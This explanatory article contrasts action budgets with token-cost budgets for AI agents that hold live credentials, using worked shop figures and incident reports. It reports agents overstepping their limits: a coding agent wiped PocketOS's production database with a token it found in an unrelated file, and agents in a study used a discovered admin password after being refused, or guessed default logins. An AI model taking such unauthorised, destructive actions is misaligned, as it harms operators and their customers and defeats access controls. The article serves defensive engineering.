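# Action budgets and token-cost budgets for AI agents with production credentials

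## What an agent with live credentials does, and what the two budgets count

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and ordinary software does it. Companies connect agents to live business systems, including customer databases, payment accounts and email. The operator pays the model's provider for the text the model processes, and some of the agent's actions change outside systems in ways that are expensive to fix. A token-cost budget caps the text a model may process, or the money spent on processing it. An action budget caps what the agent may do to outside systems, counted in actions, value moved or possible loss.

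Commercial software for running models routinely includes token-cost budgets. Action budgets for AI agents are newer, and researchers have so far tested designs for them mostly in simulations and on benchmarks.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text. To do anything else it needs tools, which are operations that a developer describes to it in advance by name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes the sequence. The application sends the model a request containing the conversation so far and the list of tools. To use a tool, the model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs the operation and sends the result back in a new request, along with everything that came before. The model then makes another call or finishes with plain text.

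For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer customers' tickets. A customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The model reads the ticket and calls a tool to look up the order, and the shop's software queries the database and returns the record. The model then calls the refund tool with the payment's identifier and an amount. The software passes the request to the shop's payment company and returns confirmation that the refund went through. Finally, the model calls a tool to email the customer.

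One pass through the loop is a step, or a "turn" in Anthropic's vocabulary, and a step can include several tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent fixing failing software tests. The agent runs the tests in its first turn, reads two files in its second, edits the code and reruns the tests in its third, and writes a closing message in its fourth. Bigger jobs can chain dozens of calls. Nobody has to watch the agent work, but the model's request for a call and the call's execution are separate events. Action budgets depend on this separation because it lets the software block a call before running it.

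### Credentials, scope and side effects

To make a tool call to a payment company, software has to present a credential, a secret key or token that gives access to the account. (These tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes.) Stripe, a large payments company, issues separate keys for testing and for real business, and its *API Reference* lists their prefixes as "sk_test_" and "sk_live_". A live key is a production credential, one that gives access to live systems and real data.

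The model doesn't need to see the key. It receives a tool's description and the results of its calls, while the key can stay in the application's code. This helps keep the key from leaking, but it doesn't restrict how the model can use the key through tool calls.

A credential's scope, the set of operations it permits, limits what an agent can do with it. For example, a key might allow reading payments but not refunding them. Stripe offers restricted keys with detailed permissions, and it has tightened the rules for agents that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* instructs developers to create a special agent key, with only the permissions the agent needs, for any autonomous program that cannot log in on a user's behalf. From December 2026, Stripe's MCP server rejects full-access secret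 keys. The server also marks creating a refund as an operation for a human to confirm, but a business that calls Stripe's refund interface from its own code decides whether to require confirmation.

In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026) pointed out that scope determines only whether a caller can perform an operation. Malhotra, an engineer at Anthropic, described an agent that ran with Malhotra's own credential and could therefore do anything Malhotra was allowed to do. Anyone who sets a budget has to settle what scope leaves open, which Malhotra listed as how much the agent can do, how quickly, what it can undo by itself, and who will notice.

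A side effect is a change that a tool call makes to the outside world. Sending an email or updating a record has a side effect, while looking up an order does not. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains four standard labels that a tool's supplier can attach to indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. The labels are hints, and a supplier can get them wrong or lie.

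Side effects differ in reversibility, which is whether someone can restore the earlier state, and at what cost. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, a proposal to price agents' actions much as an insurer prices exposures, applies a simple test to databases. A command that overwrites a value counts as reversible if the old value is recoverable. A command that drops a whole table does not. *Revisable by Design* (2026) draws finer lines, with four classes of action:

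- actions that change nothing, such as reading an order;
- actions with an exact inverse, such as changing a delivery address when the old one is on file;
- actions that someone can only compensate for, at some cost, such as an email with a wrong promise in it, which the shop can correct but not unsend;
- actions that nobody can compensate for, such as deleting the only copy of a record.

Real actions, such as refunds, can be harder to classify than the shop examples in that list. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a business can cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand in Stripe's web dashboard. An employee who spots a mistaken card refund quickly may therefore be able to reverse it, but the agent that issued it cannot. Once the cancellation window closes, the shop has to ask the customer to return the money.

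The shop's residual loss is the loss that remains after every available undo, refund or recovery. Mohammadi (2026) proposed in *The Irreversibility Budget* that an action budget should count this loss.

### What a token-cost budget counts

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, typically words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens. Providers charge by the million tokens, with a higher rate for output, which the model writes, than for input, which it reads. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens for the small Claude Haiku 5.5, for prompts of ordinary length. The far more capable Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

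Anthropic also charges for tool descriptions, calls and results at the usual token rates. A few tools that Anthropic runs on its own machines carry an extra fee, such as $10 per 1,000 web searches. For tools that the customer's software runs, the price doesn't depend on what the call does. A request to refund $500 costs about as much as a request to refund $5 because the two contain about the same amount of text.

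Operators usually cap this spending at a gateway, a relay through which an organization sends its requests to model providers. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a typical one. The operator sets a dollar limit and a time window. After each request, the gateway calculates the cost from the token count and the model's price and adds it to a running total. Once the total reaches the limit, the gateway rejects further requests with error 429 ("too many requests") until the window resets. An operator can set a separate limit for each user, team or agent.

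The cap can be in dollars or tokens, and agentgateway's *Per-key dollar or token budgets* describes both. The two are similar, because the dollar figure is the token count multiplied by a price. Anthropic documents a similar gateway for its own applications, with sample caps of $500 a month per developer and $100 a day per contractor.

Developers can also put the cap inside the agent's own loop. Anthropic's development kit has settings for the maximum cost of a run and the maximum number of turns. The turn limit counts passes through the loop. It is a little like an action budget, but a turn that reads a file counts the same as a turn that deletes one.

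### What an action budget counts

An action budget needs a meter in the runtime, the software that executes tool calls, rather than at the gateway. The engineering blog tianpan.co observes that the gateway handles model traffic, while side effects pass through the runtime. Just before a call runs, the runtime has the tool's name, the arguments and the user the agent is working for, so it can identify, for example, a refund and its amount.

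The simplest unit is a count, such as ten deletions an hour. A count suits actions that are similar to one another, but it treats a $5 refund and a $500 refund as equal. The natural unit for payments is the amount of money moved, so a budget might cap the total an agent may refund in a day.

Possible loss is the hardest unit to measure because someone has to estimate it. Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents shows how it differs from value moved. If a purchase is a mistake, the buyer recovers three quarters of the order's value on average, but sometimes much less. To allow for a bad case, the runtime deducts 52% of the order's value from the budget, so a $10,000 order uses $5,200. The amount an action takes from the budget is its charge. The runtime keeps the running record of charges, called the ledger, out of the agent's reach.

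The two budgets also tend to have different owners. The model provider's invoice goes to whoever pays for software, usually the finance department, which has good reason to cap it. Finance is less able to judge how many customer records an agent should be allowed to delete in an afternoon. The advice on tianpan.co is that the product side should set the budget for irreversible actions, and that each action's owner should decide how heavily it counts. In a shop, the head of customer service might be in charge of refunds and the database administrator in charge of deletions.

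| | Token-cost budget | Action budget |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tokens, or dollars paid to the model's provider | Actions, value moved or possible loss |
| Place of measurement | The gateway that carries model traffic, or the agent's loop | The software that runs the tools |
| Usual owner | Finance | The owner of the affected system |
| Example | $100 a day of model use for each contractor | $250,000 a day of possible loss across a group of purchasing agents |

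The term "action budget" is not used consistently. *The Irreversibility Budget* and *Insuring Every Action* both describe action budgets without using the term, and *R^3-Bench* (2026) uses it for something else. That benchmark gives a model a set of problems and a fixed number of tool actions to use on them. Each counted action uses one unit whatever it does, and the software blocks further counted actions when the units run out. The mechanism is close to a count-based action budget, but its purpose is to test how well the model rations its effort, and the count does not reflect harm. *BAGEN* (2026) is also concerned with economical use, in this case of tokens, and asks a model partway through a task to estimate how many more it will need to finish.

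### Two meanings of a dollar cap

Both examples in the table are in dollars, so they are easy to confuse. When the shop's agent refunds a customer $30, the shop owes its model provider slightly more for the tokens used in handling the ticket, and its balance at the payment company falls by $30. The gateway adds the token charge to its total but doesn't record the refund as money spent, because it processes the figure "30" as ordinary text.

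"The agent has a limit of $100 a day" can therefore describe two different arrangements. If the shop will pay at most $100 a day for the model, the limit is a token-cost budget. If the agent may refund at most $100 a day, the limit is an action budget, even though it is measured in dollars and even if the finance department chose the number.

Stripe imposes a limit of the second type on every business that uses it by preventing total refunds on a payment from exceeding the original charge. Mohammadi's simulated purchasing agents also have one, a cap of $50,000 per order. Neither limit depends on how much text a model processes.

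### The shop's figures

The shop and all its numbers are invented. On an ordinary day, its agent handles 100 tickets and issues about 20 refunds averaging $30 each, for a total of about $600. The agent's production credentials let it read, edit and delete order records, email customers, and issue refunds of up to $500 per call.

The shop caps its spending on the model at $20 a day. It assumes a price of $10 per million tokens, input and output combined, and 5,000 tokens per step, about as much text as two average web pages. Most of those tokens are input, because every request repeats the conversation so far. Each step costs 5 cents, so $20 pays for 400 steps, an average of four per ticket.

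The assumed price is realistic for the strongest models on sale in late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50. If 4,800 of a step's 5,000 tokens are input and 200 are output, the average price is about $9.30 per million tokens for the first model and $11.60 for the second. Smaller models cost far less, so the same $20 would pay for many more steps with one of them.

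The $20 a day is a token-cost budget. The $500 ceiling on a single refund is the only limit on actions the shop has set so far.

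## Why a cap on tokens or spending does not stop cheap, damaging actions

The shop's $20 daily cap limits damage somewhat, because the agent cannot act without calling the model. That limit is far too high to be useful, and lowering the cap does not fix the problem. A harmful step uses about as many tokens as a useful one, so any budget large enough for the agent's work is also large enough for the worst actions its credentials allow.

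### The worst loss under a cap

Suppose an agent takes a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. Let c(a) be the token cost of an action, and let ℓ(a₁, …, aₙ) be the total loss that the whole sequence causes. Under a cap of T, the worst loss is:

L(T) = the largest ℓ(a₁, …, aₙ) among all sequences with c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ T

The cap T limits only token costs. If T covers one step, the agent can still take any action available in one step, so L(T), the worst possible loss under the cap, is at least the loss from the most damaging of those actions. L(T) falls to zero only when T is too small to cover any step, and then the agent can't do any work either.

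In the shop, $20 pays for 400 steps. An agent that issued one $500 refund per step could refund up to $200,000 in a day, compared with about $600 on an ordinary day. To reach that maximum, it would need 400 past payments of at least $500 each, since payment companies such as Stripe reject refunds larger than the original charge. Deleting every order takes only one database command, which the agent's credentials permit.

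| Daily cap | Steps | Average tickets handled | Most the agent could refund, at one refund per step | Can it delete the order table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 400 | 100 | $200,000 | Yes |
| $10 | 200 | 50 | $100,000 | Yes |
| $1 | 20 | 5 | $10,000 | Yes |
| $0.20 | 4 | 1 | $2,000 | Yes |
| $0.05 | 1 | 0 | $500 | Yes |

Halving the cap halves the number of customers the agent can help, but the agent can still delete the table. It might need a step or two to find the table's name first, but a budget that covers one average ticket is enough for three steps of preparation.

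If no action could cause more than k dollars of loss per dollar of tokens, a token cap of T dollars would limit the total loss to k × T. For the shop's refunds, k is 10,000, because a step that costs 5 cents can refund $500. Limiting refunds to $1,000 a day would therefore require a daily cap of 10 cents, which pays for only two steps. For deletions, k depends on what the order data is worth to the shop, but any cap high enough to let the agent work would still allow a large loss.

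A dollar cap also allows more steps when models get cheaper. If the shop switched to a model that cost a tenth as much, the same $20 would pay for 4,000 steps. The refund ceiling would rise to $2 million with no change to the agent's permissions.

A lower cap reduces the risk of a disastrous deletion by giving the agent fewer chances to make one. If each step has a small probability p of causing such a deletion, n steps have a probability of roughly n × p, so halving the cap halves the risk. But the risk for each ticket handled stays the same, and the shop would get the same overall reduction by running the agent only in the mornings.

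In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a working paper on insuring agents' actions one at a time, Chen (2026) writes, "Agent actions are not tokens." Chen's scheme charges for each tool call that changes an outside system in a way the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse by itself, but not for the model's reasoning or generated text.

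Chen proved a guarantee for a budget in these units. Before an action runs, the software makes a deliberately high estimate of its charge. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the action doesn't run as requested. Otherwise the software deducts the estimate and lets the action proceed. The total deducted can't exceed the starting budget, so if every estimate is at least as large as the true charge, the total of the true charges can't exceed it either. If there is only some probability that all the estimates are high enough, the guarantee holds with that probability.

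The result depends heavily on the estimates, which someone has to produce, and the amounts deducted from the budget measure risk rather than the money eventually lost. Still, the budget limits a quantity that reflects harm. A token cap works by the same subtraction, but the number of tokens an agent uses doesn't reflect harm.

### When the gateway checks

Token caps also act late. According to tianpan.co, the usual order is that the model returns a response containing tool calls, the gateway counts the tokens, and the runtime executes the calls. The gateway checks the total against the cap only when the agent next calls the model. If a response with three tool calls takes the total past the cap, all three run before the gateway refuses anything.

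A token or spending cap may not stop a damaging action because requesting one takes few tokens. A model may use thousands of tokens to work out what to do and then only a few dozen to request a deletion or payment. By the time the total reaches the cap, the request may already be on its way to the runtime.

The worst-case loss is also higher if the agent can make several calls in one response. The $200,000 ceiling is based on one refund per step. If each extra refund adds 200 tokens to a step, counting both the request and its result, a step with ten refunds uses 6,800 tokens and costs 6.8 cents. A $20 budget then pays for about 294 steps, or 2,940 refunds. At $500 each, the total is about $1.5 million.

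A better gateway could estimate the cost of each model request in advance and refuse any that might exceed the cap. This would prevent overspending, but it wouldn't limit the agent's actions, because the check happens before the model writes the tool call. A gateway that read the tool calls in the response and held some of them back would be enforcing an action budget.

Stopping an agent mid-task can also cause problems. If the shop's $20 budget runs out after the agent refunds half the price of an order but before it closes the ticket, the agent may find the ticket still open the next day and refund the other half.

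### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

The two main accounts come from writers with an interest in the story. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway engineer Abdelwahab published the company's reply a few days later, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had already contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab was defending the company whose software had carried out the deletion. The two writers agree on most of what happened up to the deletion and disagree about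 the rest.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the storage that holds a service's data. To do that it needed an API token, a credential for sending commands to Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway offers.

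The agent then sent Railway a single request, volumeDelete, with the identifier of a production volume. Railway's API required no confirmation and deleted the volume immediately. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including an instruction never to run destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked about its past behavior generates new text that may not reflect what caused that behavior. But Crane also reports that the rules the agent cited match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own, which suggests that written rules were in place and did not prevent the deletion.

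Neither account reports what the agent's model usage cost during the run, but the destructive request was about three lines long, so a spending cap could have blocked it only by stopping the agent partway through a routine testing task. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, called the incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*.

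On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked every reservation and new customer since. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were still paying through Stripe but had no accounts in the restored database.

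#### What the accounts disagree about

Crane was wrong to write that every Railway token carries full powers over the account. Abdelwahab listed tokens that are limited to one workspace or one project and can be restricted further to one environment, and conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A project token for staging would have kept the agent away from production. But Crane's token was for managing domains, and if those were production domains, a project token for production might still have allowed the deletion. Crane did have a point about limiting tokens to particular operations, because Abdelwahab mentions such permissions only for third-party apps that log in on a user's behalf.

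Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. According to Crane, Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site "disaster backups" for every customer.

Railway's documentation supports Crane on which backups a customer could rely on. Wiping a volume deletes all its backups, according to Railway's *Backups*. Railway's Postgres database guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, adds that only copies exported off-site survive the deletion of a project or volume. The most likely way to reconcile the accounts is that PocketOS lost every recent backup it could restore by itself, while Railway's staff could reach another copy that customers couldn't see.

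The length of the recovery depends on when one starts counting. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later agreed that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane added that Cooper had stepped in as soon as he found out. Yet Crane's first post describes alerting Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and quotes a reply. The 30 minutes therefore seem to cover the repair but not the whole outage, which lasted from Friday afternoon until Sunday or Monday, depending on the report.

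It is also unclear whether PocketOS got everything back. Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS had all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full," while PC Gamer reported that Railway had recovered "a more recent backup," which could lack data added between the backup and the deletion. None of these accounts gives the age of the restored copy.

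#### The same call, eleven days earlier

*Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) is a support request sent to Railway on April 13, before the incident, so the publicity did not influence it. The customer reported that a database service had ended up with two conflicting volumes. They had used volumeDelete to remove one, and had picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, gave them 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API did not.

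The request doesn't mention an AI agent. The API call was dangerous whoever or whatever made it, and Railway's staff knew how it behaved. Customers could have learned this from Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which already warned that the call permanently deletes the volume and all its data. The employee didn't offer a disaster backup in the reply, although PocketOS recovered its data less than two weeks later. The outcome may have depended on how much attention the customer attracted, unless the two cases differed in some way that isn't clear from the thread.

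#### Railway's change

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to volumes deleted through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288*. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. An agent can still send the same request with the same token, but the owner now has two days to notice the deletion and undo it.

The change may not have covered every way to cause the same loss. In June 2026, whoszsubham reported accidentally deleting a live project with Railway's command-line tool (*Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, 2026). Railway replied that deletions by command line or API were still immediate and permanent, and that it couldn't restore the data because the customer had configured no backups. This seems inconsistent with Abdelwahab's assurance that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer configures any. Railway's storage team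 went to look for surviving data, but the thread closed with no result posted.

By August the delay was working for volumes. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained that a volume was still there after repeated attempts to delete it through the API, and Railway's support bot replied that the volume was in its 48-hour retention period. One explanation for the June case is that deleting a whole project is a separate operation from deleting a volume, and the new delay didn't apply to it. Another is that the support reply was out of date.

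### What token-cost budgets do prevent

Token-cost budgets solve a different problem, which is agents running up unintended model bills. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 such incidents from 2023 to 2026, drawn from 21 software projects for building or running agents. The largest reported loss was about $2,150, for a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

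Khan, an independent researcher, searched public issue trackers on GitHub for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop" and kept 110 of the 167 candidate reports. These were the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged a gap in its budget controls, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

A second rater independently classified the reports and agreed with the first on 89% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.84. The raters used four labels: fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. These don't map exactly onto Khan's count of 63, so that count is less firmly established. The raters agreed much less on the causes, with a kappa of 0.44.

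Khan searched specifically for overruns, so the catalogue shows that they recur across projects but not how common they are. Khan also looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget-related keywords and found candidate cases in 12, though only one person classified the cases.

Retry loops are the largest group in the catalogue, with 27 of the 110 reports. In a retry loop, a tool call fails and the agent keeps trying it. Each attempt may cost only a few cents, but the loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. A token-cost budget is the right control for this failure because the loss is the model bill. If the shop's agent got stuck in a loop that changed nothing in external systems, the budget would limit the loss to about $20.

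It could go somewhat over $20, because many caps don't strictly limit even spending. One report in the catalogue describes a single model call of up to 2 million tokens. At the shop's assumed price, that call would use the entire daily budget, and a gateway that counts usage only after each call would allow it even with one cent left.

Khan tested five existing controls on a retry loop with a 2-cent cap. Three limited steps or turns rather than dollars, and the other two tracked dollars but checked only after each model call returned. All five overspent in 30 of 30 runs. Khan's own program, which reserves a high estimate of the cost before each call, never overspent. In a similar test with other models and a cap of about half a cent, step and turn limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap.

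Agents working in parallel can also exceed a shared cap. Khan gave three agents a shared cap of 0.06 cents, and each made one call that cost 0.023 cents. Each agent checked the shared counter, waited for the model's response and only then recorded what it had spent. In all 30 runs, all three agents checked the counter before any had recorded a cost, so they spent a total of 0.069 cents. When Khan added a lock, which made each agent check the counter and reserve its share before the next could check, the total stayed under the cap in all 30 runs.

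The model settings in these tests made repeated runs nearly identical, so the perfect scores show how the failures work but not how often they would occur in practice. The fix also has a drawback, since the lock let only one of the three agents make its call. Each reservation was larger than the call's actual cost, and two didn't fit under the cap at once. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call turns out to cost.

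OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, lists runaway bills and harmful actions as separate risks in the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. "Unbounded Consumption" covers excessive use of the model, which can exhaust a service or run up its owner's bill. The remedies include quotas and rate limits on requests. "Excessive Agency" covers damaging actions by a system that has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. For this risk, OWASP recommends removing unnecessary tools and permissions and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. It also suggests limiting the rate of actions, which reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, from December 2025, has an entry for the misuse of tools but none devoted to consumption.

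### Token use as a warning sign

Even if a token cap can't bound the damage, unusual token use might reveal that something is wrong. Retry loops show up plainly in token counts, and in tests of RATION, a proposed scheme for limiting agents, runs under attack used more tokens than ordinary ones.

The signal works best for long, repetitive failures. Suppose the shop's agent spreads its 400 steps evenly over a ten-hour day, or 40 steps an hour, and an alert goes off when an hour's use reaches twice that. An agent stuck issuing $500 refunds, one per step, would set off the alert after 80 steps. By then it could have refunded $40,000. If somebody responds immediately, the loss is much smaller than $200,000, but it is still more than two months of ordinary refunds.

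A single destructive call gives almost no warning. The PocketOS deletion was one short request in the middle of a routine task, and an alert a minute later would have come after the volume was gone. High token use is also often harmless. In an example from tianpan.co, a 100-token call deletes a customer's record, while 50,000 tokens of reasoning answer a question without using any tool. An alert based on tokens would flag only the reasoning.

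Some expensive mistakes don't change token use. Suppose the shop's agent misreads a new refund policy and issues its usual 20 refunds at $500 each instead of $30. The shop loses $10,000 rather than $600, but the agent still handles 100 tickets in 400 steps, and the model bill is still $20. A running total of refunds would pass the usual $600 on the second refund.

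## Working out how much damage a credential allows, and reducing it

To choose sensible limits on an agent's actions, an owner has to know how much damage the worst of those actions could do. The blast radius of a credential, agent or call is everything it could damage if it goes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before somebody has to authorize something new. Telling the agent in its prompt not to make a call doesn't shrink the blast radius, because the agent can still make the call.

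To estimate the possible damage, the owner lists every credential the agent holds or could find, and the operations each one permits. For each operation, the owner records how many objects it can affect, how fast the agent can repeat it, how much could be restored, and how long a person would take to notice and stop it.

### Listing the credentials

Owners can easily miss credentials they never meant the agent to have. The PocketOS agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task, and such files are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. A separate survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which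 2,117 were valid.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) measured how often agents use a credential they come across. The researchers gave agents database tasks under a restricted login, with an administrator's password stored in one of the production tables. In 4,032 trials, the password appeared in the agent's results 106 times, and the agent used it in 24 of those. Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, accounted for all 24. Most cases came from one task, a change to a table's structure that the restricted login couldn't make. After the database refused the change, the agent searched the tables, found the password and made the change as administrator.

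In another task, the agents never saw the password, but in 127 of 288 trials they tried to log in under names they had guessed, such as "admin" and "root." The database refused every attempt. An inventory should also include default accounts, because a guess might succeed on a less carefully configured system.

The list should also include services that can issue new credentials or act on the agent's behalf. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an agent that can't delete a backup directly may get the same result through one of these services.

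### Listing what each credential permits

Permissions are often broader than people remember. In December 2025, an outage disrupted part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The newspaper's sources blamed Kiro, which had reportedly chosen to "delete and recreate the environment," according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year*.

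Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls," not AI. It said the "brief" interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second incident. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and Kiro asks for authorization by default.

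The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can delete an environment only if its role allows it. An accurate list of the role's permissions would have shown the risk under either explanation. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

An operation's name can also mislead. Antipov (2026) describes an example in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live Supabase database of a personal website. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares database structures. The command needs a scratch database, which it wipes before use. The agent gave it the address of the live database, so the command wiped that instead.

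The wipe reset all 22 tables, erasing data that included users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the command rebuilt the database from outdated files that didn't include them. The developer recovered part of the data from backups and other sources, and had to rebuild and refill the site.

An inventory that listed the command as a harmless comparison would have missed this, so the inventory has to cover what each operation does with the worst arguments the agent could supply. The labels that come with tools are only a starting point. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compared such labels with its own draft ratings of how reversible each tool's effects are, and found that they differed for 118 of 481 tools. The draft ratings are also unsettled, since a reviewer working with AI assistance approved 148 ratings and only 75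 of them matched the draft.

### The estimate

With the list complete, the owner can make a rough estimate for each operation:

loss = min(objects in reach, rate × time to stop) × loss per object × share not recoverable

- Objects in reach are the records, files, payments or customers that the credential lets the operation affect.
- The rate is the number of objects the operation can affect per second or minute at full speed, which may be much faster than the agent's usual pace.
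- The time to stop runs from the first harmful action until no more can take effect. It includes the time a person needs to notice and decide.
- The loss per object is what it costs the owner if nobody can restore the object.
- The share not recoverable is the residual loss as a fraction of the full loss. It is 0 if the owner can restore everything and 1 if nothing.

The "min" is there because an agent can't destroy more objects than it can reach, however long it runs.

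The worst single call needs its own line. If an agent deletes records one at a time, a quick response saves most of them. If one command deletes the whole table, there is nothing left to save by the time anybody responds. For a single call, the formula becomes:

single-call loss = objects one call can reach × loss per object × share not recoverable

A faster response can't reduce this figure because it doesn't depend on time. The owner should keep both results, since each calls for different protection.

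A file deletion in September 2026 illustrates these terms. A developer had asked Claude Code to repair copies of some software without touching the originals. The test folder contained 614 links to the developer's live files, and a cleanup followed the links and deleted what they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files, 48,218 of them live, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. A second TechRadar article, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. Both articles rely on the same Reddit post, which is no longer online.

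That is about 466 live files a second, with the total rounded to 48,000. If the deletion ran at an even pace, stopping it after 35 seconds would still have lost about 16,300 files, roughly a third of the total.

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026), which described a system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers OpenAI's own research infrastructure, not developers' laptops or customers' databases. It also stops only the model. The job's own code keeps running while the system refuses the code's requests for more output, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). No model issues 466 tool calls a second, so ordinary code must have been deleting the developer's files, and cutting off the model would probably not have stopped it. If one tool call started that code,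 the whole deletion belongs on the single-call line.

People usually respond more slowly than automated systems. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI built the kill switch after a research model got around internet restrictions in September. A monitor detected the behavior and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later. At 466 files a second, an agent could delete about 4.2 million files in that time. With a delay that long, only the number of files the agent can reach limits the loss.

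The estimate is crude because it treats objects as interchangeable, and they rarely are. The September cleanup, for example, also destroyed the file contents stored by Git, the software that kept the project's history. Git could still list thousands of filenames but couldn't restore the files. Losing those contents early in the 103 seconds would have made every later deletion worse.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a more formal definition. For an agent p, the maximal blast radius is:

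BR(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_consumed(p)}

Here R(S(p)) is the set of resources within the agent's scope, and blast(r) is a score from 0 to 1 for the damage associated with resource r. The β terms are the agent's budget and the part it has already used. The radius is every resource within scope whose score fits in the remaining budget. The paper proves that if an agent hands work to a sub-agent with a narrower scope and no more remaining budget than the agent has, the sub-agent's radius can't be larger than the agent's. The formula doesn't include time or rate because the software updates the budget before each action. The definition suits a system that already enforces an action budget, but the rough estimate also works without one.

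### Checking what can be restored

The share not recoverable is the easiest term to get wrong, because owners tend to count backups they have never tried to restore. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, found this out on February 26, 2026, and wrote a first-hand account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata. He managed the course platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file.

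Grigorev was working on a new laptop without the state file, so Terraform began building duplicates of infrastructure that already existed. He told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file to the laptop. The agent unpacked it into the working folder without Grigorev noticing. It then proposed "terraform destroy," a command that deletes every resource listed in the state file, and he let it run.

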